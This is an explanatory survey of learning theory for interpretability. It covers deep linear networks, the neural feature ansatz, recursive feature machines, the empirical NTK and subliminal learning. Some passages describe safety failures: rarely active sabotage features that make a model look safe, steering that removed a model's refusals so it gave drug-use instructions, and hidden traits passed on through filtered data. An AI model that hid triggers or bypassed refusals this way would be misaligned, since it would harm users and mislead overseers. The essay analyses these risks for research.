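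Neural networks have no obvious counterpart to the distance between atoms. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for a scale. One is the length of text over which a property persists. The topic or the speaker's mood may last for pages, while grammatical number may matter for a few words. Another option is to rank the patterns in a kernel by their eigenvalues and keep only the largest. They use *implicit* renormalization to mean the way a network itself discards detail, and *explicit* renormalization to mean a tool that simplifies a trained network. A good tool would use a scale that matches the network's own.

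They most want *separation of scales*, which means that changing only the details a coarse description of the network leaves out can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a known amount ε. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations well on average, but it doesn't limit how much the unreconstructed part can affect that behaviour.

A worst-case guarantee is hard to give because tiny changes can add up. In the kernel-regime network with a million units, a tool that discarded changes of a thousandth in an activation would have discarded the changes that removed half of the error. The guarantee has to cover such coordinated changes, so it isn't enough to show that each discarded detail is small.

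The researchers propose to build a toy model for studying scale, much as Elhage and colleagues built toy models to study superposition. It would be a simple network, trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which one can see how features combine into coarser ones. They also propose a general tool that extracts descriptions at several levels of detail from real models, and they hope it could eventually outperform sparse autoencoders.

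Neither exists yet, and Greenspan and colleagues leave their development to future work. They warn that finding the right scale is largely a matter of experiment, that the physics may carry over only as an analogy, that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models, and that guarantees that hold in toy models may weaken in real ones. They expect the first rigorous results in restricted settings. To support the larger claim, someone would have to state a bound for a trained language model, search for discarded changes that break it, and fail to find any.

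One of the failures they describe would be particularly serious for safety. In physics, "dangerously irrelevant" quantities shrink as the description gets coarser but still affect behaviour at large scales. Similarly, a feature that is inactive on almost every input but triggers sabotage on the rest could look irrelevant by most measures, and a tool that discarded it would make a dangerous model appear safe.

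## Predicting which features training will produce

The depth-to-width ratio roughly indicates how far a network's features move during training, but not what they become. Someone searching a model for dangerous features would learn more from a theory of which features training tends to produce. For some very simple networks, theorists can calculate this from the training data alone.

### Birds first, canaries later

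If we remove φ from a network with one hidden layer, we get a *deep linear network*, which multiplies the input by one table of weights and the result by another. A single table could compute the same functions, but with two tables, the update to each depends on the other, and this changes the order in which the network learns things. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of training.

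Suppose a network has to learn about two birds. The input is (1, 0) for a canary and (0, 1) for a robin. Each of the six outputs should be 1 if the bird has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. Both birds have wings, have feathers, can fly and lay eggs. Only the canary is yellow, and only the robin has a red breast.

A singular value decomposition splits this table of birds and properties into two *modes*, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with strength s. One mode gives the birds the same weight and represents what they have in common, while the other gives them opposite signs and represents how they differ. Each bird has five properties and they share four, so the strengths are √(5 + 4) = 3 and √(5 − 4) = 1.

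For each mode, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when the product u = ab reaches s. With small training steps, the weights change at the rates

rate of a = b(s − ab)

rate of b = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(s − u). A model with a single table of weights has no second factor that must grow first, so its u grows at the rate s − u.

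The extra factor of u makes the curve S-shaped. Growth is very slow at first because each layer's update is proportional to the other layer's weight, and both weights are tiny. It is fastest at half strength and then slows down as the error disappears. Starting from u₀, a mode reaches half strength at time

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

where one unit of time is 1/η training steps. From a start of 0.001, the shared mode takes 1.33 units and the difference mode takes 3.45. In the single-layer model, both take 0.69.

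| Time | Shared mode, deep network | Difference mode, deep network | Both modes, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At time 2, the deep network's outputs for the canary are 0.98 for each shared property, 0.52 for "yellow" and 0.47 for "red breast". It has learned the properties the two birds share but barely distinguishes between them. The single-layer model outputs 0.86 for each of the five correct properties and 0 for "red breast".

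The hidden layer goes through the same stages. The angle between the activation vectors for the two birds starts at 90 degrees, falls to 15 degrees at time 2, and rises to 60 degrees by the end. In the kernel regime, this angle would hardly change. The targets also affect how fast the deep linear network learns each pattern, which they don't do in a kernel method. If the birds shared only one of their five properties, the strengths would be 2.45 and 2, and the modes would reach half strength at almost the same time, at 1.6 and 1.9 units.

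The theory also predicts what a network will leave out if it has too few hidden units. A network with a single hidden unit can learn only one mode, and Saxe and colleagues show that the only stable outcome is to learn the strongest. This network would output 0.5 for "yellow" and 0.5 for "red breast" on both birds, however long it trained.

These formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the modes don't overlap in the hidden layer at the start. When Saxe and colleagues started linear networks from small random weights instead, the formulas were still a good approximation. They also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items with 1,000 properties, generated from a branching tree like a family tree of species. They found similar learning curves, but warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), a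 later analysis by Saxe and others reproduced several features of how infants' concepts develop, including progressively finer distinctions and temporary "semantic illusions". The canary's temporary red breast seems to be one of these illusions.

According to Simon and colleagues, small initial weights and additional layers both strengthen the preference for strong modes. If the starting value in the original example were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two modes would reach half strength at times 0.56 and 1.10, so the difference mode would take only about twice as long as the shared one. This fits the link between small initial weights and feature learning in the student–teacher experiments.

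The theory gives interpretability researchers reason to expect broad distinctions with many consequences to appear before narrow ones. It doesn't predict what any single unit will do, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the training of the modes unchanged. It is also unclear how much of the theory still holds once the nonlinearity φ is restored. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyzes ReLU networks by calculating how modules built from linear networks train, but there is no equally simple formula for a language model.

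### Weights that follow the gradient

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, started from nonlinear networks and looked for a regularity in their trained weights. They proposed the *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). For the first layer of a trained network f, with its hidden weights in the rows of a table W, it states that

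WᵀW is proportional to the average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs

The left side measures how much weight the layer gives to each direction in the input. The right side is the *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input number, not with each weight as in the neural tangent kernel. Under the ansatz, the layer gives most weight to the directions in which a small change to the input would most affect the output.

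For example, take f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and four inputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The gradients are (2, 2), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, −2). Their plain average is zero, which would wrongly suggest that the inputs don't matter. Multiplying each gradient by itself before averaging prevents the cancellation and gives

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 |

The main direction of this table is (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and the direction (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0. If the ansatz holds, the hidden units of a network that has learned this function respond to x₁ + x₂ but not to x₁ − x₂.

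The reason is easiest to see with one training example x and hidden weights that start at zero. Every update to a unit's weights is then a multiple of x, so every row of W is too. The gradient of the output is a weighted sum of these rows, so it is also a multiple of x, and both sides of the formula are proportional to xxᵀ. Random initial weights add a term to the left side that is unrelated to the task. In the kernel regime this term dominates, and the ansatz fails.

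Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between the two sides of the ansatz was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation for the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998. On the tabular tasks, the team made agreement more likely by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting the initial weights before comparing, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn what training added.

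The AGOP can reveal that a network uses the wrong features. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 91 percent accuracy, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percent when the researchers gave everyone in the test photographs the same lips, compared with 27.2 percent when they gave everyone the same eyes. The network presumably relied on the eyes because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up as well.

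The proofs cover much less than the experiments. Most are limited to a single training example, a single training step or a two-layer linear network. The theorem for deep ReLU networks assumes infinitely wide later layers with random weights, and it holds for any first-layer weights, so it can't explain why training produces some weights rather than others. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate about the main directions, and report that theorists can explain it only in part.

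The formula is also hard to use for prediction because both sides describe the same trained network, and one can't calculate the gradients until training is over.

### A kernel method that learns features

Radhakrishnan and colleagues partly got round this difficulty by taking the gradients from a different model. A kernel predictor also has an AGOP, and one can use it to improve the kernel. They start with a kernel that depends on the distance between two inputs,

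K(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

where the table M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. At first M counts all directions equally. The algorithm, called a *recursive feature machine* or RFM, then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a kernel predictor to the training data with the current M.
2. Calculate the predictor's AGOP over the training inputs.
3. Use the AGOP as the new M.

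In the example with x₁ + x₂, suppose the first fit is good enough to give the correct AGOP. The points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have the target 0, and the new M reduces the distance between them from 2.83 to zero. The kernel now ignores x₁ − x₂, which doesn't affect the target, so its measure of similarity depends on the targets. However, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) also have the same target, and the new M increases the distance between them from 2.83 to 5.66. An RFM can stretch and shrink directions in the input, but it can't build a feature such as (x₁ + x₂)², as a deeper layer could.

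The features it does learn are close to those of a network. On 12 tasks using photographs of faces, the main direction of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in the first layer of a trained network. So for these tasks, one can predict the most important first-layer feature without training a network.

RFMs can also *grok*, which is surprising because they fit their training data exactly in the first step. One experiment used 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks, each marked in the corner with a small star whose colour indicated the correct label. A network soon classified almost all of its training pictures correctly but only about 80 percent of new ones. With more training, it learned to use the star and reached 99.4 percent on new pictures. The RFM's test accuracy rose from 55.8 percent to 100 percent as M came to concentrate on the star. This shows that a long delay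 between fitting and generalizing doesn't require gradient descent on a network's weights. The star was visible in the pixels, though, so it was much easier to discover than the sines and cosines of modular addition.

On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs had an average accuracy of 85.4 percent, compared with 79.4 percent for neural networks, and trained in 40 minutes instead of five hours. Feature learning accounts for only 1.6 points of the difference in accuracy, since the same kernel with M left unchanged reached 83.8 percent and already outperformed the networks.

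### Finding concepts in language models

In *Aggregate and conquer*, the same research group later applied RFMs to the activations of language models (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025). They collect prompts that a person or a program has labelled as belonging to a concept or not, such as harmful and harmless requests. At each layer, they train an RFM to predict the label from the activations at the prompt's last token. The main direction of the RFM's AGOP becomes the layer's *concept vector*. They use these vectors for steering and monitoring, much like persona vectors. They steer at every layer and token, and they detect a concept by combining the readings from all layers in a final predictor.

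They tested detection with two Llama models and a Gemma model on seven benchmarks for hallucinations, toxicity, harmful content and untruthfulness. The next table gives the accuracy of hallucination detectors that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Best detector with an RFM (%) | Best detector without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 |
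| HaluEval, general | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 0.4 |
| FAVA | 68.4 ± 4.0 | 66.1 ± 3.8 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 ± 5.3 | 68.6 ± 5.7 |

In each case, the best alternative used ordinary linear or logistic regression. The RFM did slightly better on all four benchmarks, but on the last two the differences are well within the variation between random splits of the data. The detectors also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reached 65.2 percent on the first benchmark and 46.2 percent on the last when prompted to judge the same texts. But unlike GPT-4o, they had trained on labelled examples from each benchmark. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading the activations, and much less from the particular method.

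Steering gives a better reason to use RFMs. Beaglehole and colleagues report that their method could steer some concepts that earlier methods, which contrast examples with and without the concept, could not. They could also add vectors together, for instance to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. The final study appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, it covers 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi, and newer and larger models were easier to steer.

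Steering helped models translate Python code into C++. It also removed safeguards. When the researchers weakened a model's concept of refusal, the model gave instructions for using cocaine. They couldn't test closed models such as Claude, because the method needs access to the activations. A developer has that access and could use the method for monitoring, but anyone can access the activations of an open model.

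RFMs are now one of several standard ways to extract such vectors. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists them alongside linear regression, logistic regression, principal component analysis, and the difference between two averages.

None of this tests the neural feature ansatz in language models. The gradients come from an RFM trained to recognize a concept, and the method doesn't compare them with the language model's own weights. As with persona vectors, a person has to choose the concept first. The method can show that a model represents refusal and where, but it doesn't predict that training will produce such a representation.

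### Why the days of the week might form a circle

A language model's training data contain clues about which features it will learn. Researchers have found that some models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the theory of deep linear networks suggests why.

Suppose we score how strongly two days are associated in text, and that the score depends only on how far apart they are in the week: 3 for a day with itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart. A linear network with one hidden layer receives a day and has to predict its scores with all seven. The modes of this table are waves that run around the week:

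| Pattern over the seven days | Number of modes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 9 |
| One wave per week (sine and cosine) | 2 | 5.05 |
| Three waves per week | 2 | 0.64 |
| Two waves per week | 2 | 0.31 |

The network first learns the constant mode, which represents what all the days have in common. Next it learns a sine and a cosine together, because they have the same strength. If we plot each day by its values on these two modes, the seven days lie on a circle in the correct order. The remaining modes are at least about eight times weaker, so the network learns them much later. With only three hidden units, it never learns them.

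The circle comes from the regularity in the scores, and nothing about the weekly cycle was built into the network. Real text is less regular, since people mention Saturday with Sunday more often than Tuesday with Wednesday, and a transformer isn't a two-layer linear network. Still, Simon and colleagues cite several recent papers, including Karkada et al. (2026), that connect the geometry of features to correlations in the data.

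If the data determine the features, different models should learn similar ones, and to some extent they do. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that the representations in language models become more similar to those in vision models as the language models improve. Such convergence would make features easier to predict, because a theory of the data would apply to many models at once. Simon and colleagues add that how similar two models look depends heavily on the measure used, and that nobody knows how widely the convergence holds.

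### Physics, biology and meaning

Simon and colleagues see these theories as parts of a future science they call *learning mechanics*. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They think learning mechanics could provide foundations for interpretability in two ways.

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are directions, that one can locate them in particular parts of a model, that few are active at once, and that complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could test these assumptions by showing when each one follows from the data and the training process, and when it fails. In the example of the week, the theory would already give a researcher reason not to look for seven separate directions.

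A theory that predicts features could also explain how mechanisms develop. Interpretability mostly describes finished networks, but Simon and colleagues compare training to evolution, borrowing the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. The deep linear network supports the comparison. If we examined it only at time 2, its assignment of red breasts to canaries would look like an odd defect, but the training dynamics explain why this error appears and why it will go away.

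So far, though, interpretability researchers have mostly found features in trained models first, and theorists have then set out to explain them. This happened with two of Simon and colleagues' own examples, the Fourier features in modular addition and *induction heads*, components that let a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Predicting an unfamiliar feature of a language model from its training data, and then finding it, would be much stronger evidence for learning mechanics.

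One might also object that the theories describe statistics, not meanings. The circle would be the same if the seven inputs were musical notes with the same table of scores, and a person has to recognize a wave over seven tokens as the week. Simon and colleagues accept much of this, writing that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself, which is why they want the two fields to work together. The objection is less serious when the inputs already have names, as the birds and weekdays do, than deep inside a language model, where neither the inputs to a layer nor its outputs have obvious names.

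Averaging is a bigger problem for safety. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. An AGOP averages over the training inputs, so a direction that changes the output on one input in 10,000 contributes a ten-thousandth as much as a direction with the same effect on every input. A researcher who examined only the main directions would find the star in the corner of the aeroplane pictures because it was in every picture, but would miss it if it had been in only one picture in 10,000.

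## What the kernel of a trained network shows

A recursive feature machine improves its kernel over several rounds of fitting. A more direct way to get a kernel with learned features is to train a network and compute its neural tangent kernel (NTK) from the final weights. The NTK has no learned features at initialization, but its formula works for any weights. Researchers call the NTK of a finite network, usually computed after training, the *empirical NTK*.

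Suppose a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a(w · x)², starts with a = ½ and w = (1, 0). The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have similarity 3 with themselves. If training changes w to (1, 1), the network computes (x₁ + x₂)²/2. The similarity of (1, 1) with itself is then 24, and the similarity of (1, −1) with every input is 0, because small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on the output at (1, −1).

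The *empirical NTK hypothesis* is that kernel regression with the trained network's kernel approximately reproduces the function the network learned. No theorem guarantees this outside the kernel regime, since the kernel was different earlier in training. The forum post *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* says that researchers have confirmed the hypothesis in some cases but don't know in general when it holds. It held in the experiment on dogs and horses by Vyas and colleagues, as long as the kernel and the network had learned from the same images. Even where the hypothesis is true, it can't be used to predict what a network will learn, because calculating the kernel requires the trained network.

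### Reading features off a kernel

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) asks whether the kernel's main patterns are features. They could be, even if the regression formula were a poor approximation.

Suppose that we have four sentences, two about plural subjects and two about singular ones. Each has similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with the other sentence of its kind and 0.2 with the rest. The kernel has these eigenvectors:

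| Pattern over the four sentences | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.4 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

The second pattern separates plural from singular, although nobody gave the kernel any labels. To score a new sentence, we multiply its similarity to each of the four sentences by that sentence's number in the pattern, then add the results. A new plural sentence with similarities 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 1.2, and a singular one scores −1.2. After the second pattern the eigenvalues drop sharply, which Lin calls a "cliff". The patterns before a cliff are the natural candidates for features.

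For a real model, the table is enormous. With N inputs and O outputs, it has N × O rows and N × O columns, and using it can take up to (N × O)³ operations, according to *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023). Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, has 262,144 outputs, one for each possible next token, so its kernel for 1,024 inputs would have about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries. Mohamadi and colleagues study a smaller kernel that adds up the network's outputs first and has only N rows and columns. They prove that it converges to the true kernel at initialization, but their evidence for its quality elsewhere is experimental.

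Lin keeps all the outputs but never stores the full kernel matrix. Multiplying a vector by the kernel takes two passes through the network's derivatives, and the *Lanczos algorithm* can approximate the top k eigenvectors from 2k such multiplications. For Gemma, Lin also replaces the 262,144 outputs with the 640 activations of the final layer. A fixed matrix turns these activations into the outputs, so one can correct for the replacement exactly.

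### Modular addition again

Lin first tested addition modulo 29 on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The network trained on 70 percent of the 841 pairs and grokked. Its kernel had two cliffs of 56 eigenvectors each. There are 28 sine and cosine waves in the first number a, 28 in the second number b, 28 in the sum a + b and 28 in the difference, so each cliff could contain two of these families. On a scale where 28 is perfect alignment and random vectors score about 1.8, the first cliff scored 27.5 for the waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b.

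The first cliff was there before training. Lin traces it to how the network receives its inputs. Two pairs are similar in the first layer's kernel only if they share a number, and the kernel treats all numbers alike. A kernel with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors even when the weights are random. So a good match between an eigenvector and a feature doesn't show that the network learned the feature, and experimenters need to compare the trained kernel with the one at initialization.

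The second cliff did come from training. Its alignment with the sum was small at first and rose smoothly, fastest around epoch 75, when test accuracy began to climb from 0 to 100 percent. *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, an earlier abstract by Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues, describes a similar change on another task. The kernel's main patterns were spurious while the network overfitted, and later they aligned with the inputs that determine the answer. Lin suggests that a developer might monitor a kernel to see when a model acquires a feature, but in these experiments the researchers already knew which feature to measure.

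The score for the sum is also less specific than it sounds. The 28 waves can be combined into any function of a + b that averages to zero, so the score shows that the kernel groups pairs by their sum, but not that it does so with waves. A one-layer transformer provided a stricter test, because such a model uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. In the run that Lin reports in detail it used two, so there were only four waves to find. The top five eigenvectors for the output matrix scored 3.97 out of 4 for the waves in a + b, compared with 0.14 for random vectors. (The fifth is probably a constant.)

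Lin computed this kernel from the gradients of one weight matrix at a time. For the output matrix, the gradients are the activations that enter it, so the kernel is h(x) · h(x′), the kernel of a network with all other weights frozen. The activations alone would therefore have given the same eigenvectors. For earlier matrices, the kernel contains more information because it combines the activations entering the matrix with how the matrix's output affects the rest of the network.

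### Grammar in a small language model

Lin then compared the two approaches on Gemma-3-270M. The inputs were 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A language-processing tool labelled the word Gemma predicted after each passage with grammatical features, such as noun or past tense. At each of the 18 layers, Lin calculated the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for one weight matrix and the top 25 principal components of the activations. For each grammatical feature and each method, Lin picked the best direction on half the passages and tested it on the other half.

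The scores below are the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Feature of the predicted word | Kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner ("the", "this") | 0.758 | 0.717 |

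In the full comparison, the kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, and its average lead across all 14 was 0.034. Some of its eigenvectors make sense without labels. For example, nearly all the passages that score highest on one layer-16 eigenvector stop just before an infinitive, after words such as "started to" or "didn't want to".

This is a promising result for such a small dataset, which Lin thinks is too small to train a sparse autoencoder. But the kernel comes from gradients of Gemma's next-word prediction, and the test is about the grammar of that same word. The best eigenvectors came from layers 12 to 16, close to the output. It would be more useful for safety to find something that the model represents but isn't about to output. The kernel also contains activations from inside each layer that the principal components didn't have, so the gradients may not fully explain the result.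 Lin acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since nobody has tested whether changing one of these directions changes the model's behaviour.

### How close fine-tuning is to linear

If fine-tuning is close to linear, kernel regression with the pretrained model's kernel should do about as well. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. They gave it 16 or 64 labelled examples per class on 14 language tasks. These are the accuracies with 16 examples and plain gradient descent:

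| Task | Fine-tuning (%) | Kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Topic of news items (AG News) | 84.2 | 82.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 |

The kernel consistently reached at least 90 percent of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Two different procedures can reach the same accuracy, so this result alone doesn't show that fine-tuning works like a kernel method. Malladi's team also checked whether the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks passed these checks too. The thresholds are lenient, and the team chose them by hand.

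Whether a task passed depended heavily on the prompt. Adding "It was [great/terrible]" to a review turns sentiment classification into filling in a blank, which RoBERTa has already learned to do. The error is small from the start, so the weights don't have to move far. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning approaches the kernel regime if a wide enough pretrained model would already solve the prompted task. On tasks where the kernel came within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the gap reached as much as 16 points without the prompt. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, which may explain why the kernel did so badly there.

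*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) extended the comparison to training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples and found that the accuracies of the kernel and of prompted fine-tuning rose together, with a correlation of 0.97. The small gap between the accuracies is better evidence that the two agree than the correlation is, because two curves that rise with more data will usually correlate.

However, five of Malladi's tasks consistently failed the checks. On AG News the kernel did well, but the best learning rate for fine-tuning with Adam was too large for the linear approximation. The experiments also used one fairly small model, few examples and simple classification, so they don't establish that the long post-training of a current assistant is close to linear.

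### What pretraining leaves behind

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) explains why fine-tuning might be lazy in one case and not in another. In its model, each feature has its own hidden weight and output weight, and the feature's effect β is the product of the two. Pretraining enlarges the hidden weights of the features it uses. Fine-tuning resets the output weights and fits a new task, and gradient descent converges to the solution that fits with the smallest penalty. The penalty depends on how the initial weights are scaled.

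For instance, let a new task have one training example with target 1. It contains a feature that pretraining hardly used, with value 1 and pretrained strength 0.01, and another that pretraining relied on, with value 0.8 and strength 1. Three limiting cases of the theory give:

| Regime | Penalty to minimize | Effect of new feature | Effect of old feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, ignores pretraining | sum of \|β\| | 1 | 0 |
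| Lazy, uses pretraining | sum of β² / pretrained strength | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| Lazy, ignores pretraining | sum of β² | 0.61 | 0.49 |

In the first regime, the network uses the single feature that most easily explains the example. In the second, it reuses features that pretraining made strong, even though the new feature is more pronounced in the example. In the third, it spreads the effect over both. Anguita's team prove that no initialization gives both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest reliance on pretraining, but a fourth, intermediate regime combines some of each. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers help a network reach this regime.

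Anguita and colleagues tested this by pretraining an image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning it on the other two, with fifty random choices of the two classes. Smaller early weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the individual settings didn't always rank in a consistent order. Fine-tuning also compressed the last layer's representation into fewer dimensions while keeping it aligned with the pretrained one. Changing only the output weights wouldn't do this, so here fine-tuning refined features as well as reusing them. The theory describes a very simple linear network and relies on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and the experiments didn't control how many features the image tasks shared.

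### If safety training mostly reweights

If safety training did stay close to linear, the features behind harmful behaviour would survive it and only be given less weight. A little further training, or a vector added to the activations, could then restore their influence. This fits the experiments in which steering removed a model's refusals and about 120 examples of secure code reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

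An overseer could also catalogue a model's features after pretraining and expect the catalogue to remain valid. But safety training would be poor at separating requests that the pretrained model treats as similar. The more the model had to learn a new distinction, the less the linear account would apply.

The evidence on real assistants is mixed. The persona directions that fine-tuning uses exist before it, but Anthropic found that post-training affected when a warning about a dangerous dose appears in the model's activations. Reweighting the final outputs alone wouldn't do that.

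A weaker version of the kernel account avoids the question of how far the weights move in total. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on assistants that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for a single training step. When a model trains on prompt x, the log-probability of each answer to another prompt x′ changes by approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

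where G(x) is the error on x, K is the empirical NTK at that moment, and A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The formula needs only a small step, so it also holds while a network learns features, provided that one recalculates K as training goes on.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time and a similarly worded harmless one 10 percent of the time. If η times the kernel similarity between the two requests is 0.1, one step of training to refuse the harmful request raises the refusal rate for the harmless one to 10.9 percent. If the kernel similarity were zero, the rate would stay at 10 percent. We would therefore expect over-refusal if the kernel depends more on a request's wording than on its intent.

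The errors can also cause problems. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers by raising the preferred one and lowering the rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same analysis to the *squeezing effect*, a problem that arises when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 19 percent, the rejected one 1 percent and some third answer 80 percent. Lowering the rejected answer raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so after one large step the third answer has 88 percent and the preferred one only 11. DPO also raises the preferred answer directly, but the answer becomes more likely only if this increase outweighs the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning, with a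 measure meant to identify harmful tokens before the model trains on them.

### Tracing an output to its training data

*Data attribution* is the task of finding which training examples caused a given output. For a kernel predictor, this can be done exactly, as in the earlier example of the system that hid an accounting error because of one bad label. For a neural network, one can use the empirical NTK as a stand-in for the kernel.

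*Helpful or Harmful Data?* combines kernel regression with *Shapley values*. An example's Shapley value is its average effect when it is added to the training set, taken over every possible order of adding the examples. In the accounting example, the three training cases have Shapley values of 0.06, 0.18 and −0.52 for the output at position 3, which add up to the output of about −0.29. Computing these values exactly requires refitting the model on every subset of the training examples. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, so fine-tuning a model on each would be impractical, but a refit with kernel regression takes little compute.

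Storing a gradient for every training example still takes a lot of memory. Random projection can shorten the gradients while roughly preserving their inner products. Malladi and colleagues use this fact to explain why *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, can work as well as training all the weights. TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, also uses random projection.

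Attribution with the kernel of a trained network can identify the training examples that made the model use a feature in a certain way, but not those that led it to form the feature. An overseer worried that a model has a hidden goal would want to identify both sets of examples.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and others showed that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically named the cat. Cloud and others found this reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

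They also gave a theorem about a single small training step, which holds when teacher and student start from the same weights. The kernel shows why it works. Let c be a question about cats and m a prompt for numbers, each with one numerical output. The teacher takes a step that raises its output on c, which changes its output on m in proportion to K(m, c). The student then takes a step towards the teacher's new output on m. This changes the student's output on c in proportion to

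K(c, m) × K(m, c) = K(c, m)²

A square can't be negative, so copying the teacher can't lower the student's output on c. If the kernel is −0.5, the teacher's output on m falls, the student copies the fall, and its output on c rises. Each further prompt for numbers contributes another square, so the effects add up. If the student had started from different weights, its kernel might be 0.5 where the teacher's is −0.5, and copying the teacher would lower its output on c. Over many prompts, the positive and negative effects would tend to cancel.

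The theorem doesn't fully explain the experiment. It covers one small training step and assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the cat experiment, the student trained for many steps and the teacher had only received an instruction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the use of LoRA. If that is right, the theorem can't be the whole explanation, since it doesn't depend on LoRA. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models.

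Developers often train one model on text written by another, and may first filter that text for signs of bad behaviour. A filter applied to the numbers would find nothing about cats. The link between the numbers and cats is in the gradients of a particular model, so an attribution method that compares gradients might detect it, if someone thought to test for cats.
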